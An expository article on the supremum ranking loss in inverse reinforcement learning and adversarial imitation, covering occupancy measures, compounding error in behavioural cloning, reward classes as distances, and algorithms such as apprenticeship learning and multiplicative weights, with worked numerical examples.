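# The supremum ranking loss: the return gap between expert and learner in inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation

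## Imitating an expert whose reward is unknown

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, collectively called the expert. The expert may be a person driving a car, or a slow planning program whose decisions a fast neural network has to reproduce. The policy being trained is called the learner.

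The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to describe. Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a system to act, needs a reward, which is a number for every step that measures how well the system is doing. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example where the reward is hard to write down, because a driver weighs many things at once and would struggle to say how much each matters relative to the others. But the driver can easily demonstrate the task and be recorded. Transport researchers now apply the idea to human choices themselves. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews methods that learn from recorded trips how people choose routes and arrange their days.

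Many imitation methods set up a game between two players. One searches for the reward function under which the expert outperforms the learner by the largest margin, and the other improves the learner under that reward. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) named the first player's objective the supremum loss. The loss is defined using how often a policy visits each situation.

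### Return as a sum over visits

A Markov decision process is the standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

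The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, averaged over many runs, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

$$J(r;\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Discounting keeps this sum finite when the task never ends, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also gives more weight to earlier rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of $\gamma=0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. He also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so $\gamma=0.99$ corresponds to an average run of 100 steps.

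The formula adds up rewards in order of time. One can just as well add them up by place, asking of each state-action pair how often the policy comes through it and what it collects there:

$$J(r;\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\;\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)\Big].$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the probability of an event when $\pi$ chooses the actions. The bracket is the occupancy measure in the form that Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use. It counts visits to the pair $(s,a)$, with a visit at time $t$ counting $\gamma^t$. Over all pairs these counts sum to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns them into a probability distribution, and this normalised version, which *RIZE* (2025) adopts among others, is the more convenient one:

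$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a),\qquad J(r;\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Return is therefore the average reward per visit times the effective length of the run. For example, if a robot spends two steps in a hallway and then stays in the kitchen for good, with $\gamma=0.9$, the hallway has occupancy $0.1\times(1+0.9)=0.19$ and the kitchen has the remaining 0.81. If the reward is 1 for every step in the kitchen and 0 in the hallway, the return is $0.81/0.1=8.1$, which matches the direct sum $0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots$.

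Both conventions are in use, and *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) defines both. When two papers differ by a factor of $1-\gamma$, the choice of convention is usually the reason. Ho and Ermon also use costs instead of rewards, which swaps their maxima and minima.

Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. Whatever enters a state must come either from the starting distribution or from some other visit one step before:

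$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

Tran and colleagues compare such equations to the conservation of flow on a road network, where the cars that leave a junction must have arrived there. Any nonnegative table $\rho$ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy, given by $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$ at every state the policy reaches. Choosing a policy is therefore equivalent to choosing an occupancy measure. This is useful because return, a complicated function of the policy, is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho$.

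### What the learner has to work with

In the imitation problem the learner holds a finite set of demonstrations, which are samples from the expert's occupancy measure $\rho_E$. It does not hold the expert's reward function, $r^*$. In Ho and Ermon's version of the problem it cannot ask the expert for more data during training either. What one would like to make small is the imitation gap,

$$J(r^*;\pi_E)-J(r^*;\pi),$$

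the expert's return minus the learner's under the true reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, take this as the definition of the goal, and the difficulty is plain: nobody can evaluate the expression, because $r^*$ is missing from it.

For any other reward function $r$ that one cares to write down, the corresponding difference is easy to estimate from data. It is the return gap under $r$,

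$$J(r;\pi_E)-J(r;\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

If the learner's occupancies equal the expert's, the gap is zero under every reward, including the true one. The learner can therefore match the expert's return without knowing the expert's reward. However, $\rho_\pi$ depends on which states the learner visits, and the simplest imitation method does not take this into account.

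### Cloning the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as an ordinary labelled data set, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. A classifier, or a regression model if the action is continuous (such as a steering angle), learns to predict the action from the state. The method needs no reward and no access to the environment.

Its weakness is that a policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks supervised learning's assumption that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases. They showed that the resulting errors compound, with a bound on the loss that grows as the square of the task's length.

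Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the states the expert visits. Its total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the result in this form. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to leave the expert's path. The other comes from the cost of leaving it, since the learner may then reach states that no demonstration covers and keep incurring cost until the task ends.

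With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$ the bound is 10, whereas mistakes that each lost one step's reward would add only 0.1. A toy problem that Swamy and colleagues call CLIFF shows how the loss can reach 10. In it, a single wrong action puts the learner in a state it can never leave. If the learner errs with probability 0.001 at every step, it spends about 4.9 of the 100 steps in that state on average. If all its errors instead fall on the first step, so that one run in ten enters the state immediately, the average rises to 10, which equals the bound. The average error rate on the expert's states is 0.001 in both cases, so a test on held-out demonstrations would not distinguish them.

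The learner can also fail without a cliff. In LOOP, another of their toy problems, it can wander into a state for which it has no demonstration and keep choosing wrongly there for the rest of the run. An expert who could answer questions during training would fix this problem. Ross and colleagues proposed such a method, called DAgger, which runs the learner, records the states it reaches, asks the expert what to do in them, adds the answers to the data and retrains. They tested it on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

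Their analysis replaces $T^2\epsilon$ by $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now measures errors on the learner's own states and $u$ bounds the damage one wrong action does if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a driver, $u$ is small on a road where they can steer back into the lane, but about $T$ at the edge of a cliff, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if the learner can query the expert as it goes.

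### Looking for a reward behind the behaviour

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish cloning, which learns how the expert acts, from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to learn why. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy under a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as a way to teach a machine a skill or to work out what a natural system is optimising.

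Ng and Russell's paper characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This large set includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. They called this problem degeneracy. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they made the expert's optimality a constraint and then looked for a reward that satisfied it and had other desirable properties. As a heuristic, they preferred rewards that separate the expert as sharply as possible from other policies, which leads to an efficiently solvable linear program. They gave versions for a fully known policy, with the reward either as a table or as a weighted sum of features, and for the more realistic case where only sampled trajectories are available.

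That heuristic is already close to the objective of the imitation game, but it cannot remove the ambiguity. Many rewards still fit the same behaviour, and a reward that reproduces today's traffic may not predict what drivers will do once a toll is introduced.

For imitation alone, a reward has an advantage over a list of correct actions because it can penalize being in the wrong state. In CLIFF, a reward function can penalize the learner for every step it spends at the bottom, while a clone trained only on the expert's states receives no signal about the bottom. Ho and Ermon concluded that compounding error is not an issue for inverse reinforcement learning, because it ranks whole trajectories. Swamy and colleagues' bounds support the weaker claim that the loss still grows with the length of the task, but linearly rather than quadratically. Inverse reinforcement learning needs access to the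 environment, because the learner has to act there for its occupancies to be measured. It also takes more computation, and many of the older algorithms ran a complete round of reinforcement learning for every reward they tried.

### Two players and one payoff

The search for a reward and the search for a policy have opposing goals, so they can be described as a two-player zero-sum game. In such a game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so a single number, the payoff, describes the outcome. One player tries to raise the payoff and the other tries to lower it.

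In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins a penny if the faces match, and the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the player who wants a mismatch switches to tails. The matcher then switches to tails, the opponent returns to heads, and this can continue indefinitely. The switching stops only when each player shows heads at random half the time, because then neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is an equilibrium, and its expected payoff, zero in this case, is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if the players have finitely many moves and can randomise, the value is the same whichever player commits to a strategy first. Real training procedures at best stop near an equilibrium, where neither player could gain more than a little by changing strategy alone.

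In imitation, the payoff is the return gap. The policy player chooses $\pi$ to lower it, and the reward player chooses $r$ to raise it. If the learner's occupancies match the expert's exactly, the payoff is zero for every $r$.

An example small enough for mental arithmetic has one state and three actions, A, B and C. The expert plays them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the learner with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Since the state never changes, the discounted sum in the occupancy measure is the action's probability times $1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $1-\gamma$ cancels that multiplier, and the occupancies are simply these action probabilities. Expert minus learner is $(0.3,\,-0.1,\,-0.2)$, so a reward of $(r_A, r_B, r_C)$ produces a gap per step of

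$$0.3\,r_A-0.1\,r_B-0.2\,r_C,$$

to be multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the full return gap.

| Reward for A, B, C | Expert's average | Learner's average | Gap per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The two policies are the same in every row, but depending on the reward, the learner does much worse than the expert, equally well, or better, as in the last row. The reward player chooses the reward under which the learner does worst relative to the expert.

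## The reward that makes the return gap largest

The reward player picks from a fixed set of functions, the reward class $\mathcal R$. The class might contain every function with values between −1 and 1, or only weighted sums of a few features, or whatever a particular neural network can represent. With the class fixed, Sikchi and colleagues write the imitation game as

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f(s,a)],$$

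where each average runs over state-action pairs drawn from a normalised occupancy measure. The supremum loss is the inner part: for a given learner, find the reward under which the expert's average exceeds the learner's by the most. The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. It stands in for the maximum because the gaps may approach a value that no reward in the class quite attains.

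The objective predates the name "supremum ranking loss". In 2007, Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* described a zero-sum game in which the environment picks the reward against the apprentice. Theorists still start from this objective. For example, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) defines its reward step as maximising the expert's value minus the current policy's.

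The name comes from other ranking losses, which train a scoring function to agree with a given order between two items. Here the items are two behaviours, the score is average reward, and the given order puts the expert first. If the reward class includes one that scores both behaviours equally, such as zero everywhere, the largest gap cannot be negative, so the worst-case reward scores the expert at least as high as the learner. T-REX, a method that learns a reward from trajectories ranked by quality, instead uses a Bradley–Terry loss, which converts a difference in score into the probability that one trajectory beats the other. Once that probability is near 1, widening the difference barely lowers the loss, whereas the supremum loss gives every unit of the gap equal weight.

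### What a small gap guarantees

Suppose that the expert's true reward $r^*$ belongs to the class, an assumption called realisability. A supremum is at least as large as the value at any single member, and $r^*$ is a member, so

$$J(r^*;\pi_E)-J(r^*;\pi)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r^*]}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal R}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f]\Big).$$

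The proof bounds the imitation gap by quantities that we can estimate from demonstrations and trial runs. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the learner reduces the largest gap to 0.02 per step, its return is at most 2 below the expert's.

The argument does not identify $r^*$. Abbeel and Ng proved an early version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and stated that the guarantee depends on matching the expert's feature averages, whether or not the algorithm finds the expert's reward. The data must still give the right averages. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) considers an expert who demonstrates the best action once in every state. A behavioural clone can copy these actions, but methods that match occupancies can fail because they match the frequencies in the data set, which differ from those the expert produces when acting in the environment.

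If the true reward lies outside the class, the loss can be zero even when the imitation gap is large. In the three-action example, if the only available feature records whether the action was A, every reward in the class gives B and C the same value. A learner that plays A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3 then has a gap of zero under every reward in the class. But if the true reward is 1 for A and B and −1 for C, the expert averages 0.8 per step and the learner 0.4. At $\gamma=0.99$, the learner's return is 40 lower than the expert's.

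The damage is limited when the class contains a good approximation to $r^*$. Let $\tilde f$ be the member closest to $r^*$, and let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest absolute difference between the two at any state-action pair. The difference $r^*-\tilde f$ can raise the expert's average by at most $\varepsilon_R$ and lower the learner's by at most $\varepsilon_R$, which adds $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound. Syed and Schapire's theorem includes exactly this term, and Abbeel and Ng describe the effect as a graceful degradation. The term grows with the horizon. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon_R=0.05$ permits an extra loss of 10.

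Ho and Ermon showed that with the largest possible class, which places no restriction on the reward, the solution matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. In practice, the learner has only a finite sample of that measure. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the sample, so a learner that matches the sample exactly can never visit them, only because the expert wasn't recorded there.

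### The reward class fixes the distance

The return gap is a sum over state-action pairs of the occupancy difference times the reward. If the reward can take any value between −1 and 1 at each pair independently, the best choice for the reward player is +1 wherever the expert goes more often than the learner and −1 wherever it goes less often. Every term then becomes positive, and the supremum is

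$$\sum_{s,a}\big|\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big|,$$

the L1 distance between the two occupancy measures. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) derives adversarial imitation as the minimisation of this distance. *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation* (2020) uses total variation, which is half of it, and justifies the choice by the same link: if the distance is small, the learner does nearly as well as the expert under any reward of bounded size.

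Other classes give other distances by the same route. Statisticians call the general form an integral probability metric, the largest difference between two distributions' averages over a class $\mathcal F$ of functions:

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[f(x)].$$

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Ho and Ermon worked out two cases. If the weight vector has length at most 1, the gap is largest when the vector points along the difference between the expert's and learner's feature averages, and it equals the L2 length of that difference. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the gap is largest when all the weight is on the single feature where the learner trails most, because a weighted average of several differences never exceeds the largest of them. Doko and colleagues state the general rule that when the weights are bounded in a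 norm, the distance between feature averages is measured in the dual norm. A limit on the $L_p$ size of the weights therefore gives an $L_q$ distance, with $1/p+1/q=1$.

None of these depends on how close one state is to another. Suppose the expert parks a car at one spot and the learner parks a centimetre to the side. The L1 distance between them is as large as if the learner had parked in the next town. If the reward is instead 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the largest gap is the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the parking example, that distance is one centimetre. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods built on such distances, treats the choice of discrepancy as the central question once imitation is framed as matching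 two distributions.

In the three-action example, the expert-minus-learner differences are $(0.3,\,-0.1,\,-0.2)$. The two middle rows of the table use one feature per action, equal to 1 when the policy takes that action. The last row depends on distances between actions, so A, B and C sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line.

| Reward class | Distance | Worst reward for A, B, C | Gap per step |
|---|---|---|---|
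| Any values in [−1, 1] | L1 between occupancies | 1, −1, −1 | 0.6 |
| Feature weights of length at most 1 | L2 between feature averages | 0.80, −0.27, −0.53 | 0.374 |
| Nonnegative weights summing to 1 | Worst single feature | 1, 0, 0 | 0.3 |
| 1-Lipschitz | Wasserstein | 0, −1, −2 | 0.5 |

The gaps in the last column are not comparable with one another, because a reward of size 1 means something different in each class. The rewards also differ in kind. The L1 reward penalizes B and C equally, although the learner overuses C twice as much as B. The L2 reward is proportional to the mismatch. The third reward is zero on B and C.

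The functions left out of a class can matter as much as those included. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest behind an expert who passed some trees on the left and others on the right. A learner that matched the expert's average action flew straight ahead into the tree. When they chose functions that depended on whether the drone swerved, but not on the direction, the learner got through.

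### A loss without a scale

Each row of the table limits the reward. Without a limit, the gap can be unbounded. In the three-action example, the reward $(c,-c,-c)$ produces a gap of $0.6c$, which grows indefinitely as $c$ increases. The same happens even if the differences are only $(0.001,-0.001,0)$. For any class that contains all multiples of its members, the supremum is therefore either zero, when no reward in the class separates expert from learner, or infinite, so it cannot distinguish a nearly perfect learner from a poor one.

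Sikchi and colleagues give the extreme case in their appendix. If the reward is finite wherever the expert goes and $-\infty$ everywhere else, a single step to somewhere the expert never goes makes the performance gap infinite.

Any cap on the size of the reward fixes this. If the objective contains only the return gap, the choice of cap is arbitrary, because doubling it doubles every gap and leaves the ordering of learners unchanged. The choice matters once the objective includes another term. Ho and Ermon add a bonus for the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and observe that scaling up the reward class has the same effect as reducing that bonus, and vice versa. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a game of this type, with an entropy term and a bounded class of linear rewards. The size of the rewards also affects how the policy trains.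 According to Sikchi and colleagues, large rewards make the optimisation landscape less smooth, and very small ones leave so little difference between good and bad actions that estimation errors can outweigh it.

A penalty on large rewards can replace the hard cap. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}c^2$ on the reward $(c,-c,-c)$, the reward player maximises $0.6c-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}c^2$ by choosing $c=0.6/\alpha$. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) adds a term in the square of the reward to the game. GAIL uses a different penalty, which turns the gap into a divergence between distributions, while the ranking loss $L_k$ uses a fixed target instead of the largest gap.

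### Matching rewards or matching action values

Swamy and colleagues interpret the whole family of methods as moment matching. A moment is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour. If a class of functions contains the true reward, a learner that matches the expert's moment for every function in the class must earn the same return as the expert. The functions to match can be either rewards or action values. The action value $Q^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the total reward collected from step $t$ onwards by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$.

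Action values enter through an identity called the performance difference lemma. For a task of $T$ steps without discounting, it gives

$$J(r;\pi_E)-J(r;\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[Q^\pi_t(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\,Q^\pi_t(s_t,a)\Big].$$

This branch measures how much better the expert's action is than the learner's in each state the expert visits, assuming the learner takes over right afterwards. Since the reward is unknown, so is $Q^\pi$, and a supremum over a class of candidate functions replaces it. The advantage is that all the states come from the demonstrations, so the learner never has to act in the environment. Behavioural cloning belongs to this branch.

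Errors can grow faster with the number of steps when the functions are action values than when they are rewards. Suppose a learner solves either game to within $\epsilon$ per step, with the functions scaled to a common size. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so over $T$ steps the imitation gap is at most about $2\epsilon T$. An action value adds up rewards over the rest of the run and can be as large as $T$, so undoing the scaling multiplies the error by another factor of $T$, and the bound becomes $2\epsilon T^2$. For each game, Swamy and colleagues found problems in which the loss grows at the same rate as the bound, so neither rate can be improved by a better proof.

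In CLIFF, the clone that makes all its errors on the first of 100 steps has an average mismatch of only 0.001 on the expert's path. A reward of −1 for being at the bottom produces a gap of about 0.1 at nearly every step, a hundred times the average mismatch. To reduce the reward gap to 0.001, the learner must fall in only one run in a thousand.

So the linear bound is a little less favorable than it looks, because a reward gap of $\epsilon$ can be much harder to reach than an action error of $\epsilon$. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that when the expert cannot recover from a mistake, a fixed rate of wrong actions can produce a return gap quadratic in $T$ whatever feedback the learner gets, and they conclude that reward matching does not fully solve the problem there. When the learner can query the expert during training, their bound is of order $\epsilon HT$, the same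 form as DAgger's $uT\epsilon$. Here $H$ is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover, which is 1 in LOOP and $T$ in CLIFF.

Reward matching also involves a harder search than matching action values. In a tree where every sequence of actions leads somewhere different, 4 actions and 10 steps give 4¹⁰, or about a million, complete paths, and a learner that matches rewards may have to search among all of them. A learner that matches action values along the expert's path makes ten separate choices among four actions. In 2021 tests on simulated robots, cloning recovered the best policy once it had enough demonstrations, which suggests that drifting off the expert's path seldom did much harm in those tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the reward-matching method needed far less data than cloning to do well.

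### Rewards nobody holds

Syed and Schapire justified the game's pessimism by arguing that, since the true weights are unknown, one should prepare for the worst possible weights. This makes sense if the class of rewards fairly describes what the expert might want and nobody can say which members are more likely. The bound then holds for every member at once, without a prior.

If the learner maximised its own return under the worst reward in [−1, 1], with no comparison to the expert, that reward would be −1 everywhere and all policies would tie. Subtracting the expert's return cancels any constant, so the reward can create a gap only through a real difference in behaviour. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, distinguish the two objectives and note that the relative one is more appropriate when a good baseline policy exists.

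If the class contains the negative of each of its rewards, as the L1 and L2 classes do, a small gap means that the learner does almost as well as the expert and, as Syed and Schapire put it, "also almost as badly", which is a problem when the expert is poor. They addressed this by using prior knowledge of which features are good and which are bad. Suppose that speed and safety are both good, and the expert averages 0.5 on the first and 0.8 on the second. A policy with 0.6 and 0.9 beats the expert by 0.1 under every weighted average of the two, so the largest gap is −0.1. The supremum loss then ranks this policy above the expert, and the learner is right to depart from the demonstrations. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another example in which the value of the game is negative and the imitator outperforms the expert.

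Pessimism is a disadvantage when the learner cannot match the expert exactly and has to choose which differences to keep. Suppose the expert likes A and B equally and dislikes C, with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The learner from the table, with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), has an L1 gap of 0.6 and a true gap of 0.2. Another learner, with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), plays B where the expert would have played A. Its L1 gap is 1.0 and its true gap is zero. The supremum loss ranks the first learner higher because it also considers rewards under which B is worse than A.

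Brown and colleagues collected examples from the literature on worst-case rewards, including a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it might be lava and a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They propose weighting rewards by how plausible the demonstrations make them. Their method samples rewards from a Bayesian posterior and maximises an adjustable mixture of the average result and the average over the worst few per cent. The weight on the worst cases should be high for a car that meets an unknown object on the road, but need not be for a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown carpet. Unlike the worst-case game, this method requires a prior over rewards, and a bad prior can rule out the true reward.

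Doko and colleagues still use the worst-case reward but restrict the class it is chosen from. The supremum loss measures only the expert's lead over the learner, so the reward player can choose a reward under which the expert performs poorly. In the three-action example, the expert averages 0.4 under (1, −1, −1), while a policy that always plays A would get 1. Such rewards are poor candidates if one believes that the expert is close to optimal, so Doko and colleagues discard every reward under which the expert falls short of the best policy by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3 per step, the worst remaining reward in the example is (1, 0.5, −1), and the gap drops from 0.6 to 0.45. The reward for B is now well above that for C, as one would expect given that the expert plays B twice as often as C.

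## Solving the game between reward and policy

The worst reward for a fixed learner often has a simple formula, and reinforcement learning can search for the best policy under a fixed reward. Solving the game means combining these two steps so that the learner ends up close to the expert. Simply alternating between them can fail, and the first algorithms avoided this by keeping every policy they found.

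### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, with each feature between 0 and 1. The return of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

is the vector of feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature. Every policy becomes a point in $k$-dimensional space. Averaging the demonstrations gives an estimate of the expert's point, $\mu_E$, and the learner has to get close to it.

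The max-margin version of the algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, $t=\max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\min_j\,w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu(\pi_j))$.
2. Stop if $t\le\epsilon$.
3. Otherwise, run reinforcement learning with the reward $w\cdot\phi$ and add the optimal policy to the collection.

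Step 1 is the calculation a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points by the widest possible strip. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post that compares the method with a related proposal, describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy found so far, and each new policy as an attempt to be classified as the expert.

When the loop stops, for every reward in the class, some policy in the collection comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert, but that policy may differ from one reward to another. Suppose the collection in the three-action example is "always A", "always B" and "always C". Under any reward, the best of these does at least as well as the expert, because an average cannot exceed its largest term, but none of them does well under all rewards.

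Abbeel and Ng therefore return a mixture of policies. They find the weighted average of the collected points that lies closest to $\mu_E$, then use its weights as probabilities to draw one policy at the start of each run and follow it to the end. The feature expectations of the mixture then equal the weighted average exactly. Drawing a new policy at every step would not have this effect. For example, if one policy walks clockwise around a lake and the other anticlockwise, a walker who chooses between them by coin toss at each step stays near the start. At most $k+1$ policies need positive weight, so a designer who would rather pick a single policy manually has at most $k+1$ to inspect.

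One can also turn the mixture into an ordinary policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) cites a theorem that the policy whose occupancy measure is the weighted average of the individual policies' occupancy measures earns the same return as the mixture. On the left shore of the lake, only the policy that went left has any occupancy, so the combined policy keeps going left.

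The projection version needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$ as the reward weights. After finding the optimal policy for that reward, it moves $\bar\mu$ along the line towards the new policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point closest to $\mu_E$.

In the three-action example, with one feature per action and totals expressed per step, $\bar\mu$ starts at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), 0.374 from the expert. The weights are (0.3, −0.1, −0.2), so the optimal policy always plays A. The point closest to the expert on the line from $\bar\mu$ to A's totals is halfway along, at (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), which reduces the distance to 0.071. The next weights are (0, 0.05, −0.05), so the optimal policy always plays B. Moving $\bar\mu$ 4% of the way toward B's totals reduces the distance to 0.055.

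Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The new policy is optimal for $w$, so it lies at least as far in the direction of $w$ as the expert does, and moving towards it must bring $\bar\mu$ closer. As long as the distance exceeds $\epsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k/(k+(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)}$. This factor is close to 1. With 15 features and a target distance of 0.05 per step, the proof allows about 52,000 rounds.

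Their driving experiment used 15 features and ran for 30 rounds. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. The policy learned from that style had a collision average of 0.133, against 0.117 for the demonstrator. They chose the policies by inspection, so the experiment shows that the collection contained a good imitation of each style but does not test the mixture.

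Zahavy and colleagues recognised that the projection version is the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises a convex function over a set by moving towards one corner at a time. The corners are deterministic policies, and reinforcement learning finds the next one. An early policy loses weight slowly because each step shrinks all the old weights by the same factor. Zahavy and colleagues therefore added "away steps", which take weight directly from policies that no longer help. The number of rounds then grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, although the constants depend on the problem.

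### Multiplicative weights and regret

Syed and Schapire gave the reward player a different rule. Their reward weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and all features start with equal weight. In each round, the policy player finds the optimal policy for the current weights. The reward player then multiplies each feature's weight by a factor that gets smaller as the learner does better on that feature relative to the expert. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then shifts weight to the features on which the learner trails. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture that picks each of the $T$ policies with probability $1/T$.

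The proof that this works rests on regret. Write $G(\pi,f)=J(f;\pi_E)-J(f;\pi)$ for the return gap. The reward player's regret is the total gap it would have achieved with the best single reward in hindsight, minus the total it did achieve. A rule is no-regret if this difference, divided by $T$, goes to zero. If $f_t$ and $\pi_t$ are the reward and policy of round $t$ and $\bar\pi$ is the mixture, then

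$$\max_{f\in\mathcal R}G(\bar\pi,f)=\max_{f\in\mathcal R}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}G(\pi_t,f)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}G(\pi_t,f_t)+\frac{\text{regret}}{T}\;\le\;\frac{\text{regret}}{T}.$$

The equality holds because the mixture's return is the average of the policies' returns, and the first inequality is the definition of regret. The second inequality holds because $\pi_t$ is optimal under $f_t$, so the expert's return under $f_t$ cannot be higher. The mixture's largest gap therefore goes to zero even if every individual policy is a poor imitation.

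Ignoring the horizon factor, the regret per round of multiplicative weights is of order $\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$, so the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to $\ln k$. Going from 15 features to 1,000 multiplies that number by about 2.5. The same change raises the upper bound on rounds in Abbeel and Ng's proof about a hundredfold, to 5 million.

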